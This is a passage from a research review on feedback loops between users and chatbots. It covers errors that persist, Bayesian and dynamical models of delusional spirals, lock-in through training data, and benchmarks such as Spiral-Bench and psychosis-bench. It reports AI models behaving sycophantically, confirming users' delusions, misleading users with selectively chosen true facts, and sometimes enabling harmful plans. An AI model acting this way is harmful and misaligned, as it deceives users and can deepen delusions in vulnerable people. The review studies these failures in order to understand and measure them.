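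Tran then examined 81 wrong answers that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had kept when asked the question a second time. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording. The new-chat result suggests that the model would have answered these questions wrongly even without the earlier conversation, whereas the chemistry model often did better on a fresh attempt. Part of this difference arises because Tran selected errors that had already persisted once.

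A user's agreement might still make a model more confident in its error, even if the answer stays the same. Tran measured confidence in several ways, which gave different results on Qwen2.5-7B. The probability that the model assigned to its answer being true barely changed when the user agreed. The confidence it stated in words fell as the conversation went on, while the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose. This last measure may reflect only how easily the model repeats itself, so its rise is not good evidence that agreement strengthens an error.

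The rationalisation "Ontario must report a month late" expresses approval of the model's remark and adds a new claim that the model can use in its forecast. If the pattern in Tran's results extends from answers to reasons, the new claim should do more harm than the approval. This is a guess, because the users in Tran's experiment gave rival answers to the original question and did not explain the model's error.

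Deference may also carry over from one turn to the next. Simhi and colleagues ran conversations in which the user kept suggesting incorrect answers. The three open models gave a sycophantic reply 25 per cent of the time when their previous reply had been sycophantic, and 11 per cent when it had not. The caution about grouping similar questions applies here too, but the first rate is more than double the second. A model could gradually become less likely to challenge a user who often offers explanations.

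### Shifting views as the context grows

A long conversation can change a model's position without any single error or correction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then repeated the questions.

In some tests, the model talked for ten rounds with another model that argued the opposite position on a moral dilemma or on whether to comply with a risky request. In these conversations, the models debated each other or one tried to persuade the other. In other tests, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did its own research online, without anyone trying to change its mind. The table shows the percentage shift in stated views after each task.

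| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

GPT-5 includes reasoning, yet it changed its stated views more than any other model when another model argued with it. Sinha and colleagues observed that the Qwen3 thinking models were protected against arithmetic slips in the conversation history, but this protection may not extend to arguments. Developers have replaced most of the models in the table since the study appeared, and newer ones may behave differently.

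The shifts were not always complete reversals of strong opinions. Geng and colleagues also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate. Most of the questions concerned moral or political judgement, so a change of view was not necessarily an error. Developers may want a model to reconsider its position after hearing a good argument.

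The researchers also tested whether the models acted on their new views, for example by having them choose between tools that implied different positions. GPT-5's choices shifted by 40.6 per cent after a debate. In the persuasion tests, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation approached ten rounds. Measuring only stated views after a few rounds could therefore miss part of the effect.

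Length alone does not explain these changes. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the largest models stayed almost perfectly accurate after a hundred turns if the history was correct, which suggests that the content of a long context matters more than its length. In Geng and colleagues' reading tests, longer texts also contained more one-sided argument. The shift generally grew as the model read more of the conservative texts, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while any shift from the progressive texts usually came early.

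These results apply only indirectly to the loop, because the models Geng and colleagues tested faced an opponent, whereas a rationalising user sides with the model. The experiments show that a conversation can move a model away from its initial position, but not that an agreeing user would push it further in the direction it had already taken.

Stored memory could carry such shifts into later conversations. Geng and colleagues mention persistent memory as a reason for concern, but they studied text that accumulated during a task, not notes saved from earlier chats. The user profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study are closer to such notes. A direct test would be to save a user's mistaken explanation in one chat and measure its effect on answers in the next.

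### When a comment corrects the model

Because models depend on the user's words, a rationalisation can mislead them, but a good comment can also correct them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured this benefit. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and used a model to insert four kinds of error: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, the altered command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

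The researchers then asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user comment about the error. They also ran the test on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems each model resolved, as judged by a third model.

| Model and type of conversation | Without the comment | With the comment |
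|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26 | 53 |

The figures for inserted errors are more reliable than those for the real conversations. The judge's agreement with human reviewers, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations.

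Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the inserted errors without comment, whereas Tran's models and the chemistry model almost never corrected themselves when the user only asked again or requested a review. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the model to improve the answer, which implies that something could be better. They had also inserted the errors into answers that were probably good, so the model may have been able to produce the right answer, while Tran's models may not have been. An error that a model can fix is probably less likely to start a loop, provided someone asks the model to look for it.

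The comments helped most where the model could not find the problem alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash repaired an inserted error only when given the comment, and asked a stronger model to choose between the two revised answers without seeing the comment. The stronger model preferred the repaired answer in just 54.6 per cent of cases. When a model cannot recognise an error, the user's knowledge may be the only source of correction, and that source is lost if the user explains the error away.

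These comments all pointed to a fault, and the researchers left positive feedback out of the real conversations. The comments on inserted errors were also accurate by design, since the model that created each error wrote the comment about it. The study therefore shows that models can make good use of accurate criticism. The chemistry experiment shows the harm when criticism is inaccurate. Neither study includes a user who wrongly defends the model's answer and gives a reason.

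### Bare, accepted and justified errors

These experiments include two of the three conditions needed to isolate the effect of a rationalisation. Tran compares a user who only asks again with one who accepts the answer, and Aneesh and colleagues similarly compare a neutral review with an endorsement. The missing condition is a user who explains why the wrong answer might be true. Both studies also score answers only as right or wrong, so they can show whether an error persists but not whether it grows.

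An experiment on the Ontario error could begin with the same false remark every time and vary only the analyst's reply:

- **Bare error:** "Forecast April."
- **Accepted error:** "Right, March excludes Ontario. Forecast April."
- **Justified error:** "March excludes Ontario because the province reports a month late. Forecast April."

The difference between the first two forecasts would measure the effect of acceptance, and the difference between the last two would measure the added effect of the reason. The accepted and justified replies both state the false claim once, so that a larger error after the justification can't come from an extra copy of the claim. *Feedback That Backfires* found that repeated text has an effect of its own.

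The existing results suggest that acceptance would change the forecast very little, but they give no comparable basis for predicting the effect of the reason. Researchers would also need to run the test on reasoning models, which may respond differently.

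## Mathematical models of the loop

An experiment can compare a few replies to the same error, while a mathematical model can follow the feedback loop for many rounds and show when the error grows or dies out. The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, so it can show that a mechanism is possible but not that people and chatbots behave that way.

### A two-line illustration

The simplest model of the loop takes two lines. Like the Ontario example, it is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Let *m*ₜ be the error in the model's assertion in round *t*, and *u*ₜ the error in the user's belief after reading it:

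*u*ₜ = *a* · *m*ₜ

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *b* · *u*ₜ

The number *a* measures how strongly the user's belief follows the model's assertion, and *b* measures how strongly the model's next assertion follows the user's belief. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *m*ₜ₊₁ = *ab* · *m*ₜ, so each round multiplies the error by *ab*.

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, the product is 0.72, and about 4 per cent of the error remains after ten rounds. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1.1, the product is 1.32, and the error grows about sixteenfold in ten rounds. Whether the error shrinks or grows depends only on the product. If a user exaggerates everything by a fifth but the model passes on only 80 per cent of what the user believes, the error still shrinks towards zero, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96.

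A rationalisation could raise *a* or *b*. The analyst turned a gap in one month into a rule about every month, which corresponds to an *a* above 1. A rationalisation also raises *b* if it persuades the model more than a bare opinion would.

The illustration lets the error grow without limit, although nobody can be more than certain. It also leaves out checks against evidence from outside the conversation. A check that removed a quarter of the error in every round would reduce the factor from 1.32 to 0.99, just low enough for the error to shrink.

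### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

The model by Chandra and colleagues describes belief as a probability, which gives it a ceiling. It concerns a fact *H* that is either 0 or 1, and the truth is *H* = 1. Their example is whether vaccines are safe. In the Ontario case, *H* = 1 could mean that the province reports on time and *H* = 0 that it reports late. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who thinks late reporting is 70 per cent likely will assert it 70 per cent of the time.
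2. The chatbot privately samples *k* pieces of evidence, each of which points towards one answer or the other.
3. The chatbot chooses one piece and tells the user which way it points. This claim may be false.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

In each round, the chatbot gives a *sycophantic* reply with probability π and an *impartial* reply otherwise. An impartial reply truthfully reports a randomly selected piece of evidence. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim, true or false, would most increase the user's belief in the opinion they have just stated.

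As a rough estimate of π, Chandra and colleagues cite tests in which leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. But those tests may not measure π. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite the same tests and note that models abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases. Rates in people's own conversations have to come from chat logs, such as those in Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

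The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In a slightly condensed form, it is

*p*ₜ₊₁(*H*) ∝ *p*′(reply | *H*) · *p*ₜ(*H*).

Here *p*′(reply | *H*) is how likely the user thinks the chatbot would be to give that reply if *H* were true. The prime distinguishes the user's idea of the chatbot from its actual behaviour. A *naive* user assumes that every reply is impartial.

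Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user's confidence in the false answer reaches 99 per cent within 100 rounds. The user starts by giving each answer a probability of one half, and the chatbot samples two pieces of evidence per round.

Each piece points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5. A piece therefore favours late reporting with probability 2/5, but would do so with probability 3/5 if the province did report late. A naive user thus considers a reply in favour of late reporting to be (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if the province reports late as if it does not. Each such reply multiplies the user's odds of late reporting by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5.

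A user who starts at even odds reaches 98.9 per cent confidence when confirming replies outnumber disconfirming ones by eleven. A lead of twelve raises confidence to 99.2 per cent, or odds of about 130 to 1, which counts as a catastrophic spiral.

### How often the user spirals

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was purely impartial. In that case, six replies in ten support the truth, so by the standard formula for a random walk, the chance that replies supporting the falsehood ever outnumber those supporting the truth by twelve is (2/3)¹², or less than 0.8 per cent.

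The rate of spiralling rose with π and was already significantly above this baseline at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it reached one half, because a completely sycophantic chatbot passes on no information about the truth, so the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. The user is also equally likely to state either answer first, but the chatbot's reply raises their confidence in that answer to 60 per cent, which makes them more likely to repeat it. Under these settings, about 74 per cent of users would end up convinced of the first opinion they stated.

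For values of π in between, the settings imply a tipping point. If the user's confidence in the false answer is *p*, a reply supports that answer with probability

π*p* + 0.4(1 − π).

This exceeds one half when *p* is above a tipping point of 0.4 + 0.1/π. At π = 0.5 the tipping point is 60 per cent, and a single misleading reply is enough to bring the user to it. At π = 0.8 it is 52.5 per cent. Below π = 1/6 there is no tipping point, and the user tends to move towards the truth whatever they currently believe. Spirals still become more common at π = 0.1, because a little sycophancy prolongs an unlucky run of misleading replies.

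To separate sycophancy from plain error, Chandra and colleagues replaced the sycophantic replies with random claims, which is like setting *b* to zero in the two-line illustration. Random errors also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than sycophancy did at every value of π above 0. When every reply is random, the user's belief drifts at random. The chance that it passes 99 per cent in the wrong direction within 100 rounds is about 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the sycophantic chatbot. In this extreme case, roughly half of the spirals would occur even without feedback from the user.

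These results come from simulations, although The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* presents them as a proof. Chandra and colleagues describe the simulation settings as arbitrary but plausible. They report that the rates depend on those settings, but that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them.

### Restricting the chatbot to true statements

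Chandra and colleagues then tested a *factual* sycophant, which can report only evidence it has sampled but still chooses whichever piece best supports the user. This restriction reduced the number of spirals, but sycophancy still increased them, significantly even at π = 0.1, because a chatbot can mislead by selecting true facts.

The restriction helps because the chatbot sometimes has no evidence for the false answer to report. With two pieces of evidence, the chance that at least one supports the false answer is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent, whereas a chatbot that can invent evidence can support it every time. Under full sycophancy, the tipping point rises from 50 per cent confidence to about 71 per cent, so a user needs a longer run of misleading replies to pass it.

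This benefit depends heavily on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from, a number Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten, the chance that at least one would favour the false answer is 99.4 per cent. A chatbot with access to a search engine can usually find many more than two, so the simulation may overstate the benefit of factual accuracy for contested subjects with a large literature.

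Batista and Griffiths analyse a similar mechanism. Their user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes this for an independent observation. Averaged over all the hypotheses the user might have stated, such examples are exactly what the user already expected to see, so the average belief does not move:

E[*p*(*h* | example)] = *p*(*h*).

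A group of such users would make no progress towards the truth, but an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis becomes increasingly confident in it. Neither this result nor the spiralling of Chandra and colleagues' naive user requires motivated reasoning.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, who tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, stated a guess and received further examples from GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule.

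Of the people given random examples of the true rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used the chatbot without special instructions. Confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and rose by 5.4 points in the second. Much like the factual sycophant, the chatbot could therefore leave people overconfident without giving them false examples.

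The evidence is less clear on whether examples that contradict the guess would help. People discovered the rule 14.1 per cent of the time when the chatbot deliberately chose such examples and 8.4 per cent when it chose confirming ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out of the group with random examples, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group with confirming examples.

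### Telling the user about sycophancy

The second remedy was tested by simulating an *informed* user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user first treats every value of π as equally likely, then estimates both π and *H* from the conversation. If the chatbot nearly always agrees, the user infers that its replies carry little information and stays close to the original 50 per cent.

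Informed users spiralled much less often than naive users at every level of sycophancy. Their rate of spiralling was still significantly above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 upwards. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder than a very sycophantic one to distinguish from an impartial chatbot that happens to agree with the user. From π = 0.8 upwards, a chatbot that made random errors caused more spirals than the sycophantic one, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions and were harder to detect.

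When Chandra and colleagues combined both remedies, informed users again spiralled less often than naive ones. But the factual sycophant misled informed users more effectively than chatbots that could invent evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy. Restricting the chatbot to facts protects naive users but can make it harder for informed users to become suspicious.

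Bayes' rule limits how often an informed user can go wrong. If the user is right about how the chatbot chooses its replies, and every value of π really is equally likely, the chance that the user ever becomes 99 per cent confident in the false answer is at most 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their assumptions. The naive user's rate climbs to 50 per cent, so most of the spirals in the first simulation come from the user's mistaken idea of the chatbot.

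The informed user also knows far more than a warning could teach a real person. This user knows the exact rule for choosing a sycophantic reply and can calculate how often each reply would occur under that rule. Tests with people are needed to find out whether real warnings work.

### Where a rationalisation would enter

The user in this model gives the chatbot an opinion but never invents a reason for it. The false belief can become more or less certain, but its content cannot expand the way the analyst's explanation did. The model therefore describes growing confidence in an error, but not errors that themselves grow, like the one in the Ontario forecast.

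The model also does not include an initial error, but it would be easy to add. A single false remark before the conversation starts would raise the user's confidence in the false answer from 50 to 60 per cent, which is enough to reach the tipping point when π = 0.5.

A rationalisation would enter the model through *p*′, the user's idea of how the chatbot produces its replies. The naive user already wrongly assumes that every reply is an impartial report. Garfinkel's students went further by inventing reasons why the counsellor might contradict himself.

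Suppose we change the model slightly, so that a user counts every reply in favour of late reporting but explains away every reply against it, which therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Even an impartial chatbot supports the false answer in four replies out of ten. The user would need twelve such replies, which would take about thirty rounds on average, to become more than 99 per cent confident in that answer. If people rationalise this thoroughly, they can spiral without any sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate such a user, and real people probably explain away only some of the evidence against their beliefs.

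The change covers only the rationalisation's effect on the user. A model of the whole loop would also have to make the chatbot's next reply depend on the reason the user gave. The simulations do not test whether giving a reason would lead to a worse answer from the chatbot than stating an opinion alone.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to people in the same position as the simulated user, who has no other source of information and cannot leave the conversation. The analyst could open the spreadsheet, and a check like that may make a real person safer than the simulated user, even if they reason less well.

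### Adding stronger feedback and outside evidence

Later models drop some of these restrictions. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier work explains the move into a delusion by heuristic arguments and case studies. They replace the separate rounds with an equation for continuous change. Let *x* be the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false belief, so that *x* = 0 means undecided. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial leaning, and without random fluctuations, the equation is

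d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − 2*r* sinh(*x*) − *k*μ.

The first term is the feedback, whose strength *a* is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The second term is the user's tendency to return to an undecided state, at a rate set by *r*. The function sinh(*x*) is close to *x* when *x* is small and grows exponentially when *x* is large. The last term is evidence for the truth, where μ is the average authenticity of the information and *k* is the weight the user gives it.

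Without evidence, the user returns to being undecided if *a* is below 2*r*. If *a* exceeds 2*r*, a slight leaning in either direction grows, as in the two-line illustration, until the second term stops the growth. For *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the user settles at about 90 per cent confidence in one of the two answers.

With the same numbers, *k*μ must also exceed about 0.90 to change the mind of a user who has settled on the false answer, or about 0.33 if *a* is only 1.5. Weaker evidence lowers the user's confidence, but they still favour the false answer. A check that would have worked early in a conversation may therefore fail after the feedback has become stronger.

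In this model, the chatbot retrieves the evidence from the internet, so the evidence is not fully independent of the conversation. If the chatbot selects only sources that agree with the user, the last term changes sign and adds to the feedback. This case is the continuous counterpart of the factual sycophant. Ghosh and colleagues do not fit the equation to any data, so the thresholds show how such a system would behave but cannot be used to estimate how much evidence a real person needs.

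*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, adds a social network. Most people in it talk to a chatbot and drift towards their neighbours' views. A few well-connected "teachers" ignore their neighbours and move steadily towards the truth. In simulations, these teachers could pull the whole network out of a false belief.

The paper also compares a few fast teachers with many slow ones under a fixed budget, defined as the teachers' share of connections multiplied by the speed at which they change their minds. A few fast teachers do better if all teachers start out more strongly mistaken than the network's average belief at its tipping point. In that case, the model's best plan is a vanishingly small number of teachers who change their minds infinitely fast. This is weak guidance for a real campaign because it depends on a budget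 that lets speed replace connections without limit.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy depends on the user's satisfaction instead of staying fixed. Satisfied users make the chatbot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral and can make a chatbot sycophantic even if it did not start that way.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

The simulated chatbots of Chandra and colleagues have no memory of their own replies. Each reply depends on the user's latest opinion and fresh evidence. Real models also continue from their own earlier text, as the experiments on repeated errors show. The two-line illustration can include this with a third number, *c*, for the share of its previous assertion that the model repeats regardless of the user:

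*m*ₜ₊₁ = *b* · *u*ₜ + *c* · *m*ₜ = (*ab* + *c*) · *m*ₜ.

When *ab* is 0.72, the error dies out if *c* is zero but grows if *c* is 0.3, because the factor is then 1.02.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated influences of this kind from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each of 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. In the researchers' statistical model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades over the following turns. A version without influence from chatbot to user fitted the data significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed their users.

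The table shows how many turns one message's influence took to halve, and how much the accumulated influence multiplied the odds of another endorsement on average. The multipliers are converted from the logarithms that Mehta and colleagues report.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average multiplier of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | 3.0 |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | 1.5 |
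| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 |

A delusional message from the user had the strongest immediate effect, but it faded fastest. The chatbot's influence on itself was weaker at first but lasted longer and accumulated. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tended to trigger sudden increases in delusional content, which the chatbot then kept going. If so, a model that includes only sycophancy omits the largest part of the loop.

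The data are observational, however. A conversation that stays on a delusional topic for an hour will contain runs of delusional messages from the chatbot even if none of them causes the next, so some of the self-influence estimated by the statistical model could be continuity of topic. The labels also do not record whether a user's message explained an earlier chatbot error or introduced a new idea, so the results cannot isolate rationalisation. The sample included only people who had had severe experiences, and ordinary conversations may follow a different pattern.

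### Loops that pass through training data

A loop can also run through many users and several generations of a model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users with added authority, and later learn the strengthened beliefs. The paper calls the result *lock-in*, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to change, whether or not it is true.

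In their mathematical model, one language model and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a noisy measurement in every round and combines all their measurements so far with the language model's estimate, which they give a weight of λ₂. The language model combines the estimates of all the people, giving each a weight of λ₁. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

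The mistake is double counting. People treat the language model as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier beliefs. Each full trip from the people to the language model and back multiplies this recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If the product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while genuine evidence accumulates at a steady rate. The accidental errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this case the group almost certainly never converges on the truth. If the product is 1 or less, it almost certainly does.

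With a single user, the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, which has the same form as *ab* > 1 in the two-line illustration. At least one side must then give the other's belief more weight than its own. With 100 users, values just above 0.1 for both weights are enough. A large group can therefore lock in a false belief even if everyone discounts the language model heavily, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

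They also ran a simulation with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each with an opinion on a contested question from Reddit. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented the summary as an authority's view. The opinions became less diverse and converged near one end of the scale on all four questions they tested. The copies had instructions to consult this authority and update their views, so the result is weak evidence of how readily people would do so.

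Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in about 838,000 WildChat conversations recorded over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster once a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

On these subjects, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test, but for one the result depended on how they measured diversity. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

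A new version also differs from the old one in ways unrelated to newer human data, and people may use it for different things. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not yet know why diversity dropped. Less diverse messages are not necessarily less accurate, because people could converge on a true belief or start using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks.

The hypothesis applies to rationalisations only if many people give the same one. The analyst's story about Ontario would have almost no weight in a general model's training data, but a later model might learn a popular explanation for a common chatbot error from thousands of users and repeat it as established fact. The WildChat study did not follow individual beliefs from users' messages into a later model, so it cannot show whether this happens.

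## Simulated conversations between two language models

The user in the Bayesian simulations states opinions but cannot give reasons for them, whereas a language model playing the user can invent reasons and add them to the conversation. Researchers can use this *simulated user* to run the whole feedback loop hundreds of times without exposing a vulnerable person to it.

### Bidirectional belief amplification

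Dohnány and colleagues call their account of the loop *bidirectional belief amplification*. The human side includes confirmation bias, which gives too much weight to information that fits existing beliefs, and motivated reasoning, which leads people towards comforting conclusions. People also tend to attribute understanding and feelings to a chatbot, which can make its agreement more convincing. The chatbot contributes sycophancy and the ability to adapt to what the user has revealed.

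When a user talks with a chatbot, each one's output becomes the other's input. If a user says they suspect their colleagues of something and the chatbot agrees, the user may take this as an independent opinion and express the suspicion more firmly in their next message. That message enters the context and makes the chatbot more likely to agree again. Dohnány and colleagues argue that in extreme cases the exchange resembles a *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs, and do not claim that the chatbot itself has any.

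This account does not fully cover rationalisation. Motivated reasoning comes closest, but the analyst in the Ontario example has no emotional stake in late reporting and assumes that the model's remark makes sense. Dohnány and colleagues do mention a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious. This finding fits Garfinkel's experiment, where students explained away odd answers because they thought the counsellor was competent.

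### The paranoia simulation

To test the account, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns. One played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch. Every conversation opened with the same message, in which the employee suspected the team had left them out on purpose but admitted they might be overthinking it.

The researchers instructed the employee to show a set level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each combination of level and persona ten times, for 300 conversations in total, which implies five levels of paranoia.

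Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The researchers then estimated how strongly each side's rating predicted the other side's next one. If *U* is the user's paranoia and *C* is the chatbot's, the results were

*C*ₜ = 0.450 · *U*ₜ₋₁ + …

*U*ₜ = 0.374 · *C*ₜ₋₁ + …

The dots stand for control terms, including each side's own earlier paranoia and the pairing of personas. Each side's paranoia had a statistically significant influence on the other's (*p* < 0.001).

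The two numbers correspond to *b* and *a* in the two-line illustration of the loop. Their product is about 0.17, so a suspicion that only passed back and forth between the models would soon fade. Where paranoia grew, the instructions or each model's tendency to continue its own earlier text must have contributed. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed also suggest that a chatbot's influence on itself is important.

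The researchers told the chatbot to reinforce paranoia in some runs, so some of the result was built into the design. They chose the personas to imitate replies that might develop over a long exchange, but the simulation does not show that a chatbot would develop them without instructions. The same model wrote both sides and rated them, so its tendencies could have affected every measurement. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

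### Spiral-Bench

*Spiral-Bench* (Paech, 2025) compares many chatbots. Each test uses three language models: one plays the user, one is the chatbot under test, and one judges the transcript. By default, Kimi K2 plays the user, with instructions to act as a highly suggestible person.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, describes a test that has 30 opening messages and runs each conversation for 20 turns. The openings range from mania and psychosis to conspiracy theories and intellectual exploration. GPT-5 checks the replies for four protective behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and five risky ones, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion. It also rates how strong each behaviour is.

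The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored more than 86 points in the first results, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. A higher score means a safer model.

These scores can depend on how researchers access a model. Most tests use the API, an interface for software developers, whereas most people use a chat page. Kirgis and colleagues tested 14 opening messages both ways. For the chat page, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

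GPT-4o's risky behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the chat page, where it was still about three times as intense as GPT-5's. Between two tests of the same API model two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed. A score may therefore be a poor guide to what users encounter a few months later.

The study had only 56 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41). It still shows why a total can be misleading. On the chat page, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less later, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on.

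### Psychosis-bench

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulated user with a fixed script. Its test, psychosis-bench, has 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, all written by a clinician on the team. The user starts with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusional idea, becomes convinced of it and finally asks for help to act on it. The scenarios form eight pairs, each with an explicit scenario that states the delusion and the harmful plan openly and an implicit one that only hints at them.

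GPT-4o-mini scored each reply for delusion confirmation, giving 0 if the reply challenged the delusion, 2 if it endorsed or elaborated on the delusion, and 1 if it did neither. It also scored harm enablement, from 0 for refusing a harmful request to 2 for complying fully. The last column of the table gives the average number of replies per scenario, out of six, that urged the user to seek help.

| Model | Delusion confirmation | Harm enablement | Safety interventions |
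|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

Au Yeung and colleagues interpret the overall average for delusion confirmation, 0.91, as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. But together with the standard deviation of 0.88, that average implies that about 44 per cent of replies challenged the delusion, just over a third endorsed it and 22 per cent did neither. The models did worse on the implicit scenarios, averaging 1.07, compared with 0.76 on the explicit ones.

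In one implicit scenario, the user heard a hum at night that seemed to match the repeating numbers they kept seeing. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned tinnitus but said such synchronisation would be unusual, then suggested that the hum might carry information. The chatbot supplied reasons for the user's odd idea, which reverses the usual roles in the feedback loop.

### Longer conversations and newer models

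Two tests from 2026 used longer conversations. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* gave fifteen models the same 30-message script, in which a user gradually moves from mild unusual experiences to psychotic ideas. The models' behaviour followed four patterns over the conversation, each of which the study links to a different way of causing harm.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London extended the conversation to 116 turns. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who believed reality was a computer simulation. The team tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after the full conversation.

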